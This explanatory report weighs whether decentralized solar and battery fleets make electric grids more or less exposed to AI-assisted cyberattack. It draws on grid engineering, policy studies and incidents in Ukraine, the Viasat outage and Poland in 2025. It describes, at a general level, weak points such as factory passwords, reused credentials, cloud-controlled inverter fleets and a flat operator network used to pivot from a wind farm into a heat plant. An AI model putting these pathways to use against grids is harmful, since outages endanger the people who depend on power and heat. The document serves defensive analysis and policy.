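# Does decentralizing the electric grid reduce or increase its exposure to AI-enabled cyberattack?

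## How power grids are controlled, and what decentralizing them changes

An electric grid is the network of power plants, lines, transformers and control systems that carries electricity from generators to customers. For most of the twentieth century, large plants produced nearly all of that electricity, and it flowed one way, through high-voltage transmission lines and then lower-voltage distribution lines to homes and factories. Over the past two decades, households, businesses and investors have added millions of distributed energy resources (DERs). These are small generators, batteries or equipment whose electricity use can be adjusted, and they connect to distribution lines or sit on a customer's premises. Rooftop solar is the most familiar kind.

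Many distributed energy resources (DERs) connect to the internet, so decentralizing a grid changes its computer security as well as its physics. Attackers have far more devices to try, most of them small. Whether this increases the grid's exposure depends on how easily attackers can get in, how much capacity one break-in gives them, and how the loss or misuse of that capacity affects supply. AI matters because breaking into many small systems has taken a lot of skilled labor, and in an AI-enabled attack an AI model does some of that labor, with or without a person directing it.

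### Balance, frequency and voltage

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration, describes operators calling on plants to produce the right amount of electricity at each instant.

Frequency shows how closely electricity supply matches demand. Grid electricity is alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. The spinning generators in conventional plants turn in step with those cycles. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and frequency drops across the whole interconnected grid. Too much supply raises it. Operators hold reserves to replace a sudden loss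 of supply, and the inertia of the heavy generators gives those reserves a few seconds to respond. If frequency still falls too far, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, and generators disconnect to avoid damage.

Voltage, roughly the pressure that pushes current through a line, varies more from place to place than frequency does. It can be too high on one street and normal a mile away. Power from rooftop panels tends to raise it and heavy consumption lowers it. Equipment runs badly or burns out when voltage strays too far from its rated value. An attacker needs control of a lot of capacity to disturb the frequency of a large grid, wherever that capacity is, but may need much less to disturb voltage if the capacity is close together.

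### Who runs the equipment

The transmission operator runs the high-voltage network and usually balances supply and demand from a central control room. Distribution operators, often the local utility, run the lower-voltage lines and control their voltage. Plant owners maintain their machines and offer the output for sale. Ownership is fairly spread out even in this older part of the system. EIA's *Existing Capacity by Producer Type, 2024* lists 23,476 utility-scale generators in the US power sector, of which utilities owned 9,814 and independent producers owned the rest.

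Rooftop solar involves companies that older grids did without. An installer mounts the panels, connects the inverter (the device that turns direct current from panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid), enters its settings, and often keeps remote access for maintenance. The inverter's manufacturer typically runs an online service that shows owners their output and delivers software updates. An aggregator signs up many owners and dispatches their DERs together as if they were one plant, called a virtual power plant. Owners join mostly for the money. The Clean Energy Council, an Australian industry body, cites figures from the country's competition regulator showing that households with solar and a battery paid an average of A$323 a quarter for energy, and A$217 if they belonged to a virtual power plant.

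Who monitors a site and who can send it commands depends a good deal on its size. The arrangements below are typical, but practice varies by country.

| | Rooftop system, 5 kW | Solar farm, 40 MW | Large plant, 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it connects | A building's own wiring | A distribution line, sometimes a transmission line | The transmission network |
| Who watches it | The owner, now and then, through an app | A remote operations center that the owner or a contractor runs | Staff on site day and night |
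| Who can change its output from afar | The manufacturer, often the installer, and an aggregator if the owner has joined one | The owner or contractor, and often the grid operator | The transmission operator, through plant staff or automatic controls |
| How many make 1,000 MW | 200,000 | 25 | 1 |

The solar counts in the last row hold only in full sun. A 40 MW solar farm connected to distribution lines is a DER, but a company runs it as a business, with contracts, engineers and usually some obligations to the grid operator. A rooftop solar system has few of these.

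### How a command reaches a generator

To control a large gas plant, computers in a control room collect measurements of frequency and power flow every few seconds and calculate how much more or less the plant should produce. The new target goes to the plant, usually over a private or leased communication line, and an operator enters it or the plant's control system accepts it automatically. To raise output, a controller opens the fuel valve, the turbine delivers more power, and meters send the result back. The computers and controllers along this path are operational technology (OT), which runs physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Power companies try to keep OT separate from the public internet. The separation is seldom perfect, since staff and suppliers often want remote access for maintenance, but commands do not normally depend on the internet.

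A command to a home battery takes a different route. If an aggregator wants 10,000 batteries to discharge at 6 p.m., its software sends the request to the inverter manufacturer's cloud servers in a commercial data center. Those servers pass the request to a gateway in each home, a communication device that may be separate from the inverter or built into it. The gateway relays the request to the inverter over a local cable or wireless link, the inverter changes its output, and readings return by the same route. Some aggregators install their own gateways and bypass the manufacturer's servers.

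Only the last connection, from gateway to inverter, stays inside the house. The gateway reaches the manufacturer's cloud over the household's broadband or a mobile connection. The aggregator usually reaches that cloud over the internet too, as do owners and installers when they log in. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common pattern for solar DERs, in which installers or end users configure the devices, and the devices are managed through cloud dashboards, web pages or vendors' software interfaces. The grid operator may not be on this path at all.

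In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a task force of the IEEE's power engineering society divides a digitalized grid into physical, information and market layers (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the tight coupling among these layers distinguishes such a grid from the traditional, hierarchical one. The battery example involves all three layers, because a high evening price triggers a message that moves power without needing a control-room engineer.

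### What an inverter's software can change

Software sets how much real power an inverter delivers, how much reactive power it exchanges with the grid, and whether it stays connected. Real power does the work, such as heating water or turning a motor. The software can hold it below what the panels could produce, and in a battery system it can switch from charging to discharging, which changes the balance between supply and demand by up to twice the battery's rating. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and equipment in every cycle and does no net work, but it raises or lowers the local voltage. Someone who remotely controls an ordinary appliance can change only its real power, as Raymaker and colleagues point out, so an inverter offers more ways to influence voltage. A rooftop inverter usually operates without outside commands. It measures frequency and voltage at its own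 terminals and responds according to settings that an installer or manufacturer entered earlier, so a change to those settings can have effects long after it is made.

### How much solar is distributed

Recent figures for three grids show how far the shift has gone, though each country uses a different cutoff between large and small generators. The US figures come from the EIA primer, and the German figures come from *Erneuerbare Energien in Deutschland* (2026), by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). The figures for Australia's main grid, the National Electricity Market, are the market operator's latest quarterly data, as reported in Xinhua's *Surging solar drives Australian renewable generation to record high for Q3* (2026). They measure average output, including at night, while the US and German figures measure capacity.

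| Grid | Large solar | Small solar | Small share of solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 (EIA) | About 151 GW at sites of 1 MW or more | 59.5 GW at sites under 1 MW | 28% |
| Germany, end of 2025 (Umweltbundesamt) | 39.9 GW on open ground | 80.0 GW on buildings and balconies | 67% |
| Australia's main grid, July to September 2026 (Xinhua) | 2.2 GW average output from large solar stations | 3.2 GW average output from rooftops | 59% |

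The United States is the least decentralized of the three. Small-scale solar output there grew from 18,812 to 92,979 gigawatt-hours in a decade, according to EIA's *U.S. small-scale solar generation has quadrupled in the last decade* (2026), but that is still only about 2 percent of the country's electricity. Utility-scale solar is also growing faster, by 34 percent in 2025 compared with 11 percent for small-scale solar (Utility Dive, 2026). The country looks much more decentralized when measured by number of sites. It had more than 6 million solar installations early this year, according to SEIA (2026), the industry's trade association. SEIA's *What does this milestone mean?* estimates that 97 percent of installations are on homes.

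Germany's two-thirds share covers all buildings, including warehouses as well as homes. Agora Energiewende's *Installierte PV-Leistung in Deutschland 2025 nach Anlagensegment* (2026) puts building systems above 25 kW at 39 GW, and smaller building systems and plug-in panels combined at about the same amount. Household-scale equipment is therefore nearer a third of German solar. The mix is also moving toward larger sites. *Growth in renewable energy in 2025* (2026), from the federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, attributes just under half of the capacity added in 2025 to buildings, whereas in 2024 buildings gained twice as much as open ground. Total solar capacity nearly doubled in the four years to the end of 2025 and passed 128 GW in August 2026, according to *Solarleistung erreicht Meilenstein* (2026), a release from the trade association BSW-Solar.

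Australia has gone furthest in moving generation onto rooftops. *Australia adds over 700 MW of rooftop solar in April-June* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that its main grid had 26.4 GW of rooftop solar at the end of June, spread across 3.9 million installations averaging a little under 7 kW each. These systems produce nothing after dark, but at noon on 4 October 2025 they met 61 percent of all demand, according to *Australia’s NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (PV Tech, 2025). Australians are now also adding home batteries, which aggregators can dispatch at any hour. They bought 183,245 in the second half of 2025, more than in the previous four years combined, according to *Australians are driving a record surge in home batteries* (Clean Energy Council, 2026). *Consumer energy resources* (Clean Energy Regulator, 2026) records another 111,000 installations in April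 to June 2026.

Operators see much of this equipment only indirectly. Australia's market operator, AEMO, treats rooftop solar as a reduction in the demand that large plants must meet. For April to June, its *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026) subtracts an average of 2,520 MW of distributed solar from 24,220 MW of underlying demand, leaving 21,700 MW of "operational" demand. US utilities do not necessarily know how much electricity the rooftops on their own lines generate, so EIA has to estimate it. Germany requires owners to register every system, but Bundesnetzagentur registered only about 430,000 balcony systems in 2025, while Umweltbundesamt assumes that people installed some 1.3 million. The gap in megawatts is small, because balcony panels make up only about 3 percent of German solar capacity, but it suggests that a complete list of devices would be hard to assemble even where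 the law requires one.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

A grid can be decentralized in the sense that it has many generators, that many people or firms own them, or that many independent controllers run them. Rooftop solar reliably brings many generators and owners, but not necessarily many independent controllers.

If 200,000 homes each had a 5 kW solar system, together they could produce 1,000 MW at midday. If all their inverters came from one manufacturer and stayed connected to its cloud, that company could switch off all 200,000 systems, even though each had a different owner. An attacker who took over the company's servers would control as much capacity as a large power plant, with no staff on site to notice or intervene. Control can also be spread out when ownership is not. If a single investor owned 25 solar farms of 40 MW each and ran them on separate control systems, with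 separate credentials and different suppliers, one break-in would give an attacker control of 40 MW.

Independent controllers are also harder to count than generators or owners, because controllers with different owners can depend on the same systems. Two competing aggregators can send commands through one manufacturer's cloud, and two brands of inverter can contain the same communication module. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many devices fail together because they share software, credentials or a controller. A grid with millions of devices may have few or many of these shared points. A microgrid, a local group of generators and loads that can run connected to the main grid or separately from it, adds an independent controller only if that controller can work without the remote services that other controllers use. The official capacity figures for the United States, Germany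 and Australia sort solar by size and location, so they don't show how many companies could turn it off.

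## Three answers to the question, and where they disagree

People were arguing about whether decentralizing a grid protects it long before most rooftop solar panels were installed, and they give three answers. Some hold that it reduces exposure because no single site matters much. Others hold that it increases exposure because attackers get many more ways in, most of them poorly guarded. A third group thinks the number of sites matters less than who can control them. The three groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and most of their disagreements are about facts.

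### Decentralizing reduces exposure

The fullest statement of this view is Amory and Hunter Lovins's *Brittle Power* (1982), which predates internet-connected inverters. The book expanded a study of the US energy supply that civil defense officials had commissioned. The two energy analysts concluded that "a few people could probably black out most of the country," and they blamed centralization. American electricity came from a fairly small number of very large machines that had to turn in exact synchrony, and it reached customers over long lines and through a few critical junctions. In their account, engineers had added one large project after another without asking how the whole system might fail.

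Their remedy starts with small units. When one fails, the system loses a small fraction of its capacity, and other units can take over. If the units are also far apart, a fire or a bomb at one place leaves most of them running.

Small units help much less if they all fail at once, so Lovins and Lovins also wanted equipment that would fail in different ways. They pointed out that a row of identical diesel generators is a poor backup because one batch of contaminated fuel can stop them all. A car's parking brake is a better backup because it uses a separate mechanical linkage and still holds when the hydraulic brakes leak.

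The Lovinses also wanted each part of the system to be capable of islanding, which means deliberately separating from the rest of the grid and running on its own generation. During the Northeast blackout of 1965, the city of Holyoke, Massachusetts, cut itself off from the regional grid and ran on its own gas turbine. By their account, those four hours of operation repaid the cost of building the turbine.

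For deliberate attacks, the argument also assumes that attackers have limited labor. YES! Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Be an American Now?*, a later essay on energy and national security, states this most directly, arguing that widespread disruption of a network of small systems would take "too many agents and too much coordination." Of the argument's premises, this is the one AI most obviously threatens.

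The Lovinses make their case more strongly in some texts than in others. *Energy Policies for Resilience and National Security*, the government report behind *Brittle Power*, claims in its abstract that a dispersed, diverse and renewable system would make major failures impossible. The book is more careful. It uses the telephone network to explain a trade-off that the Lovinses also saw in power grids. Extra junctions and links give calls more ways around a broken one, but they also give intruders more ways in. Standardized parts worried the Lovinses too, because all of them share any design flaw. They suggested standardizing the features that let equipment connect, such as voltage, and varying the features most likely to cause a failure.

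They even objected to a now-familiar kind of inverter that switches itself off whenever the power line goes dead, because it leaves a house with its own generator dark in a blackout. They thought other equipment could protect repair crews just as well, and warned that without better design, small renewable sources might repeat the old vulnerabilities.

*Brittle Power* lists eight meanings of "decentralized." Several describe hardware, such as the size of each unit and how widely the units are scattered. Others describe the user's position, including whether people can control and understand their energy source and how far they depend on a distant company for it. Rooftop solar that a manufacturer manages from its own servers is decentralized in the hardware senses but much less so in the others. The Lovinses' model was the computer industry of the 1970s, which had begun to replace central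 mainframes with networks of small machines that could each keep working if the network failed. A home battery that relies on commands from a manufacturer's cloud is closer to a mainframe terminal. A successful attack on a fleet of such batteries would therefore not refute the book, which recommended a different kind of system.

In the *Preface to Brittle Power*, written for a re-release about 20 years later, they complained that their policy advice had changed little and that federal policy still promoted the most centralized and vulnerable energy sources.

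The solar industry makes a current version of the argument. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe, credits distributed generation in its executive summary with reducing Europe's dependence on "single, high-impact targets." The study's example is the Metcalf substation, where gunmen damaged 17 transformers in 2013. But DNV does little to demonstrate this advantage. The study covers remote access to solar inverters and leaves out break-ins at grid operators and other kinds of power plant, so it can't show which design is safer overall.

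### Decentralizing increases exposure

Raymaker and colleagues, a team led from Georgia Tech, describe internet-connected solar equipment as an "expanding and poorly secured attack surface." The security company Forescout calls it an "insecure ecosystem" in its SUN:DOWN research. Forescout sells products that detect vulnerable devices, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The academic team has no such product, but it set out to estimate the worst that attackers could do rather than what they are likely to do.

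The argument begins with a finding by Raymaker and colleagues that anyone on the public internet could reach more than 66,000 solar devices and monitoring systems. Large plants have weaknesses too, but they employ staff whose job includes finding them.

Some of the best support for this premise comes from SEIA, the US solar trade association, which doesn't share the conclusion and has an incentive to play the problem down. *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar & Storage Industry*, its 2026 white paper, concedes that many distributed systems rely on the internet for monitoring and control, and that their owners may have little security knowledge or money. It adds that cyberattacks on solar and storage have so far been much rarer and milder than attacks on the rest of the energy sector.

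The least prepared owners face the least regulation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets North America's mandatory cybersecurity standards for power plants. According to SEIA, these standards cover solar plants of at least 75 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, which excludes a 40 MW solar farm as well as rooftop systems. NERC has begun to register the owners and operators of inverter-based plants above roughly 20 MW, and had added 561 of them by May 2026. These companies must now follow eight standards on operations and planning, but none of NERC's cybersecurity standards applies to them yet. Systems on distribution lines stay outside the rules even if the 75 MW threshold changes, and depend on voluntary guidance and the terms of their contracts.

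This matters mainly if small systems can together affect the grid, and Forescout argues that they can. Citing earlier research, it says attackers would have to control 4.5 GW of generation to force European operators to cut off customers. That is less than 2 percent of Europe's solar capacity of about 270 GW. But the percentage understates the share of panels attackers would need, because it treats installed capacity as if it were output. They would need a larger share in cloudy weather and could not reach 4.5 GW at night, when panels produce no power.

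Earlier studies imagined attackers switching millions of power-hungry household appliances on and off together, and assumed that the attackers already controlled them. Raymaker and colleagues argue that an attacker would need orders of magnitude fewer inverters, because inverters can also change voltage. If they are right, having millions of devices on a grid protects it less than it might seem, because a small minority could do the damage even if most stayed secure.

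In Forescout's scenario, though, attackers exploit weaknesses in manufacturers' systems to take over a whole fleet of inverters, rather than breaking into homes one at a time. Three companies dominate the European inverter market. The scenario is therefore at least as much an argument about concentrated control as about the number of entry points. The manufacturers have since fixed the weaknesses Forescout reported.

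### It depends on who controls the devices

The DNV study for SolarPower Europe opens by praising distributed generation, but its main subject is concentrated control. European rules generally make the operator of an energy system responsible for its security, including the security of whatever its suppliers provide. A utility has lawyers and engineers to make suppliers meet security requirements. The operator of a rooftop system is a homeowner, who may not know which companies can send commands to the inverter. Installers, manufacturers and aggregators increasingly have that access. The study finds that they don't face the usual requirements for operators of critical infrastructure, so the legal duty falls on someone else or on nobody.

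On this view, a grid can have the weaknesses of both centralized and decentralized designs. Its hardware is spread across millions of unguarded places, yet a few remote controllers can switch off much of it. DNV's simulations suggest that attackers who gained control of 3 GW could seriously affect Europe's grid, and more than a dozen manufacturers control well over that amount.

The study sorts the risks into three kinds: flaws in the devices, break-ins at companies with remote access, and a company's deliberate misuse of that access in cooperation with a government. Patches, strong passwords and training for homeowners would not stop deliberate misuse, which involves no break-in, so the study recommends limiting who may hold remote control. Arguments about how easily attackers get into small sites tend to leave out deliberate misuse.

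DNV's analysis depends heavily on the assumption that every company with remote access can start and stop an inverter, change its settings and replace its software. DNV bases this on its own assessments of solar sites, where it often found weak access controls, and accepts that the assumption won't hold for every installation. Where a company can only read data, counting its inverters overstates its control over the grid.

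SolarPower Europe reaches a conditional conclusion that decentralizing can improve security "with the right approach." It wants security duties to apply to whoever remotely controls capacity above a threshold, however small the individual sites. As a trade association, it has an interest in an answer that lets its industry keep growing, but its proposals would put new obligations on solar manufacturers and service companies, and the study says that cost competition has sometimes left security controls minimal. SEIA similarly says that virtual power plants in the United States need extra security precautions because they manage large groups of DERs through a central platform.

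The US government's answer is also conditional, but on something different. In *DOE Cybersecurity Report Provides Recommendations to Secure Distributed Clean Energy* (2022), a release announcing a longer study, the U.S. Department of Energy judged that a cyberattack on the DERs of the day would have a negligible effect on grid reliability, depending on grid conditions. The study itself covered the following ten years. Concentrated control is dangerous only once there is enough capacity to control, and the United States has added a lot of solar since 2022.

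### Five points that divide them

The disagreements below are stated separately, but they are harder to settle that way. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite recent work in which the physical, operational and digital sides of a grid's resilience interact, so studying one alone misses the damage from several failing together.

Raymaker and colleagues and Forescout think small sites are easier to enter than large plants. Lovins and Lovins partly agree, since they accepted that a network with more junctions is easier to penetrate. It would help to compare how intruders got into each kind of site and how much skill it took. Decentralizing does increase this part of exposure if the same groups get into small sites through default passwords and fail at large plants, but it may not if equally simple methods work on large plants. The rarity of attacks on solar that SEIA describes is weak evidence either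 way, because attackers had little reason to target solar while it supplied little power.

Sharing a control system increases how much capacity an attacker can gain from one break-in. As a hypothetical example, 25 solar farms of 40 MW each have separate control systems, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting into each one, independently of the others. The attacker has about a 93 percent chance of getting into at least one farm, but only about a one in six million chance of getting into 13 or more and so controlling over half of the 1,000 MW. If all 25 farms instead share one controller that is just as hard to enter, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of getting nothing and a 10 percent chance of getting all 1,000 MW. The average loss is 100 MW in both cases, but with the shared controller, one break-in can take all the capacity, as it could at a single large plant.

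Intrusions that stop at a single site would support Lovins and Lovins, while evidence that one company's account or server can control hundreds of megawatts, with nothing in between to limit it, would support SolarPower Europe.

**How much capacity a grid can lose before supply fails.** To interrupt supply, attackers must disable more capacity than the operator's reserves can replace, or cause a problem that reserves don't solve, such as disturbing local voltage. If the threshold is low, they could reach it by breaking into many poorly defended sites, which would favor the view that decentralizing increases exposure. If only a big manufacturer or aggregator controls enough capacity to reach it, exposure depends on who holds that control. If reserves can absorb even the loss of a whole fleet, the U.S. Department of Energy's 2022 judgment still holds and the Lovinses' optimism looks justified.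 The threshold may well differ between an island and a continental grid.

**Whether AI removes the protection of having many sites.** In the earlier example of 25 separate solar farms, suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of breaking into each one from 10 to 50 percent. The average loss grows fivefold, but the chance of losing more than half the capacity rises from one in six million to one in two. This calculation assumes that break-ins are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows how seemingly strong protection can disappear when each site becomes moderately easier to enter.

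Ordinary scripts can already repeat one intrusion against many identical devices, so the answer depends mostly on how well AI handles sites that differ. If AI systems could break into many dissimilar sites with little skilled help, that would weaken both the labor premise and the Lovinses' argument from diversity. Their argument would still hold if AI systems stalled on unfamiliar equipment, or if defenders used AI to fix weaknesses just as quickly. SEIA expects AI to help both attackers and defenders. Attackers may also use AI mostly against manufacturers and aggregators, where one successful intrusion yields the most capacity, in which case control of the devices would matter more than their number.

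**Whether islanding limits the damage.** Lovins and Lovins cite an analysis of New York's 1977 blackout that estimated essential services such as traffic lights need only several percent of a city's demand. A few hundred megawatts of local generation might have kept them running. According to the analysis, this would require supervisory controls to send power to those services first, and the controls would give an attacker another target. Towns that kept hospitals and water pumps running on local generation through a real cyberattack would be strong evidence for the Lovinses' view. If most inverters shut down along with the grid, decentralizing gives attackers more ways in without adding this protection. If an island can't start or stay balanced without a manufacturer's cloud, whoever controls that cloud can also disable the backup power.

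## What past intrusions show about large and small sites

The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers all took place in Ukraine, where attackers got into the electric network's control centers and substations. Elsewhere, attackers have cut communications with wind and solar farms, and in Poland they wrecked equipment at about 30 of them on one day, but nobody lost power. This record seems to support the Lovinses' view that a grid with many small sites is harder to black out, though the details of the Polish attack weaken that support. The attackers had enough access to do more than they did, and they used one small site to get into a larger one.

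### Ukraine's control centers and substations

*Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, an analysis by Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, classifies the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as attacks on centralized infrastructure. The 2015 attack targeted distribution companies' control centers, and the 2016 attack targeted a transmission substation.

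On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect lines to the rest of the network, at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also disabled communication equipment, so control-room staff could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, the control systems still did not work fully, and staff were running parts of the network manually.

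A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware switched off a single transmission substation near Kyiv. This cut off about 200 MW of demand, roughly a fifth of what the capital uses at night. Staff at Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, switched to manual control and restored supply in a little over an hour. The attackers may have wanted a much longer outage. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective equipment so that reconnecting the lines would damage them, but that part of the attack failed.

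Two more attacks followed Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In April, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the security company ESET stopped an attempt to switch off high-voltage substations, which officials said could have cut power to about two million people. On 10 October, during a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities, attackers caused an outage through a substation control system. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, described the attack publicly 13 months later but did not say how many customers lost power or for how long.

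In 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity companies could cut power to a population the size of a city because each company's control system operated many substations. They disconnected lines between the power plants and the customers, and left the plants themselves alone. A grid that replaced its large plants with rooftop solar would still need most of those lines, the substations and the control centers. The Ukrainian cases are therefore good evidence that centralized control of a network is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that large power plants are.

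Past intrusions also show how much recovery depended on people being able to reach the equipment. A distribution company can send crews to a few dozen substations in an evening. If an attacker disabled 200,000 rooftop inverters and each needed a visit, reaching them all would take months.

### Losing contact with wind and solar farms

An early American case involved sPower, a Utah company that ran wind and solar farms in several western states. On 5 March 2019, someone exploited a known flaw in its firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between networks, and made them restart repeatedly for about ten hours. Each restart cut communications between the control center and some of the farms for less than five minutes. The farms had around 500 MW of capacity and kept generating throughout. A software update from the firewalls' manufacturer fixed the flaw. The attacker may not have known that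 the firewalls belonged to a power company.

The Viasat attack affected far more capacity. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a European satellite internet network operated by the American company Viasat. Western governments later blamed Russia and said the main target was Ukrainian military communications. The German turbine manufacturer Enercon used the same network and lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 GW. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Technicians had to replace modems or install other connections, and Enercon needed about eight weeks to reconnect more than 95 percent of the turbines.

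The turbines kept running because each one has its own controller, which adjusts the blades to the wind without instructions from headquarters. Solar inverters would also keep running because they follow stored settings. A home battery that waits for an aggregator's command to discharge would not discharge if it lost its connection.

Losing contact still causes problems. An operator who can't see a turbine can't tell whether it has developed a fault, and a grid operator who can't reach a solar farm can't order it to produce less when there is too much supply. Germany avoided the second problem in 2022 because grid operators had other ways to communicate with the wind farms, so its federal information security agency expected no effect on grid stability.

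The 11 GW in the Viasat case is well above Forescout's 4.5 GW threshold for forced cutoffs in Europe, but the comparison overstates the danger because nobody has reported that the attackers could send commands to the turbines. They broke a connection that the turbines could run without. The case still shows that a single supplier can become a shared weakness for thousands of separate machines without owning, operating or building any of them.

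### Poland's wind and solar farms

The attacks most relevant to decentralization took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power (CHP) plant, which produces electricity and heats buildings. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, attributes all of the attacks to the same group and compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

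Each farm feeds the grid through a substation that raises the voltage to 110 kV. The substation normally has no staff on site, and the distribution operator monitors the farm and sends it commands through a controller there. The attackers got into the substations' networks and disabled these controllers, some beyond repair. They also disabled other communication equipment and, at some farms, wiped the computers that display the site's status. Distribution operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating, as the German wind turbines had in 2022.

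Every affected farm had a remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and required a password but no second proof of identity. Some of these devices had known flaws that had gone unfixed for long periods. The attackers erased the records, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got past the devices. It notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many. Much of the equipment inside the substations still had its factory-set passwords.

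These shared weaknesses count against the argument that attackers would have to defeat small sites one at a time. The earlier example of 25 separately controlled solar farms looked safe only because success at one farm did not make success at the next more likely. In Poland it probably did, since the attackers hit 30 sites on one day, which is hard to explain as a run of independent break-ins. CERT Polska doesn't say how many other farms they tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Dragos also lists standardized configurations among the features of distributed energy that make attacks repeatable.

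The Lovinses recommended varying the equipment, and the Polish case gives that advice mixed support. The farms used controllers from two manufacturers, but the attackers had a way to disable each kind. Different passwords did help. Where a farm's display computer didn't have the usual administrator password, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived.

Some standardization was also useful. Polish distribution operators typically require farms to communicate with them over a simple serial link that carries a narrow range of messages. CERT Polska thinks this makes it less likely that an attacker who has taken over a farm's substation can then attack the operator's own network.

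### How much generation was at risk

CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to create a risk of interrupting generation at the farms, but it doesn't explain why they left generation running. They may have lacked the knowledge to stop it, or cared more about destroying equipment. The farms' continued generation is therefore not strong evidence that they were well protected.

CERT Polska also concluded that losing all 30 farms at once would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at the time, which is better evidence for decentralization. The result might not hold at another time, because a farm's output changes with the weather and a grid's reserves change with the hour. Dragos warns that attackers could cause real disruption if they learned more about particular sites or got into more of them at once. CERT Polska's conclusion doesn't rule this out, because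 it covers only 30 farms on one winter day.

Some accounts put the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW. One of them, ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, equates that with roughly 5 percent of Poland's total power output but doesn't identify who made the estimate. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, drew on Dragos's findings for its summary, but the figure isn't in Dragos's own article or its public summary of a longer brief, *ELECTRUM*. CERT Polska's account of the farms gives no total.

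The 1.2 GW figure is plausible. It averages 40 MW across 30 sites, an ordinary size for a farm with a 110 kV connection, although the total may also include the CHP plants. The percentage needs careful reading because it implies a national total of 24 GW, which is close to Poland's demand on a winter day but only about a third of its installed capacity. If 1.2 GW is right, it is less than half of DNV's 3 GW threshold for serious effects on the European grid, to which Poland is connected, and this is consistent with CERT Polska's conclusion about stability.

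### The two Polish heat and power plants

The large CHP plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska found traces of intruders there between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, though it could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both intrusions. The intruders stole information, took particular interest in the plant's industrial control systems, and obtained accounts that let them move freely through its network. On 29 December they tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, on the plant's computers, but security software detected and blocked it.

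This allows an unusually close comparison between a large site and small ones. The attackers used the same wiper at some of the farms, where it ran and damaged the display computers. The large plant does not seem to have been much harder to enter. There too, the attackers came in through a remote-access device, using accounts that required only a password. The plant did better because it could detect and stop the malware once the attackers were inside. This only partly supports the view of Raymaker and colleagues, and of Forescout, that small sites are easier to break into. The Polish evidence suggests that large and small sites may differ more in what happens after a break-in. A large plant can also afford the monitoring needed to catch malware more easily than the owner of a single solar farm can.

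The attack disrupted a smaller CHP plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, more severely. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reconstructs the attack. The attackers began working in the plant's network at about 5:30 in the morning. At about 7:00, a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water stopped, and the plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together. The attackers had also locked staff out of the controllers for this equipment.

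Staff began to restore the plant at about 7:30, resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of the programs that run them. The attackers were still in the network and stayed until after 10:00. CERT Polska describes the outage as short without giving its exact length, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The plant's staff did not realize this was an attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the attacks on the farms and the larger plant. It needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had got in.

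The attackers reached the CHP plant from a wind farm. From one of the substations they had already broken into, they entered a private mobile data network that a distribution operator used to communicate with energy sites. The network's settings let any device contact any other. The attackers searched the network, found a controller at the plant that still had its factory password, and used it to enter the plant's operational technology (OT). They then spent 11 days studying the plant. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the sites along this route had no direct relationship apart from sharing the network.

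None of the three general answers to the question covers this kind of risk in much depth. They mostly concern how much capacity an attacker gains by taking over small sites, and the wind farm gave the attackers very little. But it also gave them a way into a plant that tens of thousands of people relied on for heat in midwinter. If small sites share private networks with large ones, each new wind farm can make the large plants easier to reach, even if losing the wind farm's output would barely affect the grid.

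This was the first known attack of its kind. Distribution operators can do a lot to prevent another by stopping devices on these networks from contacting each other. But CERT Polska's surveys found the same permissive settings at many Polish organizations, and it believes they are widespread in other countries.

### How close Poland came to a blackout, and who was responsible

Accounts of the danger differ widely. A senior Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. In July 2026, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* repeated that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, a news report on the sanctions, described the threat as a loss of heating.

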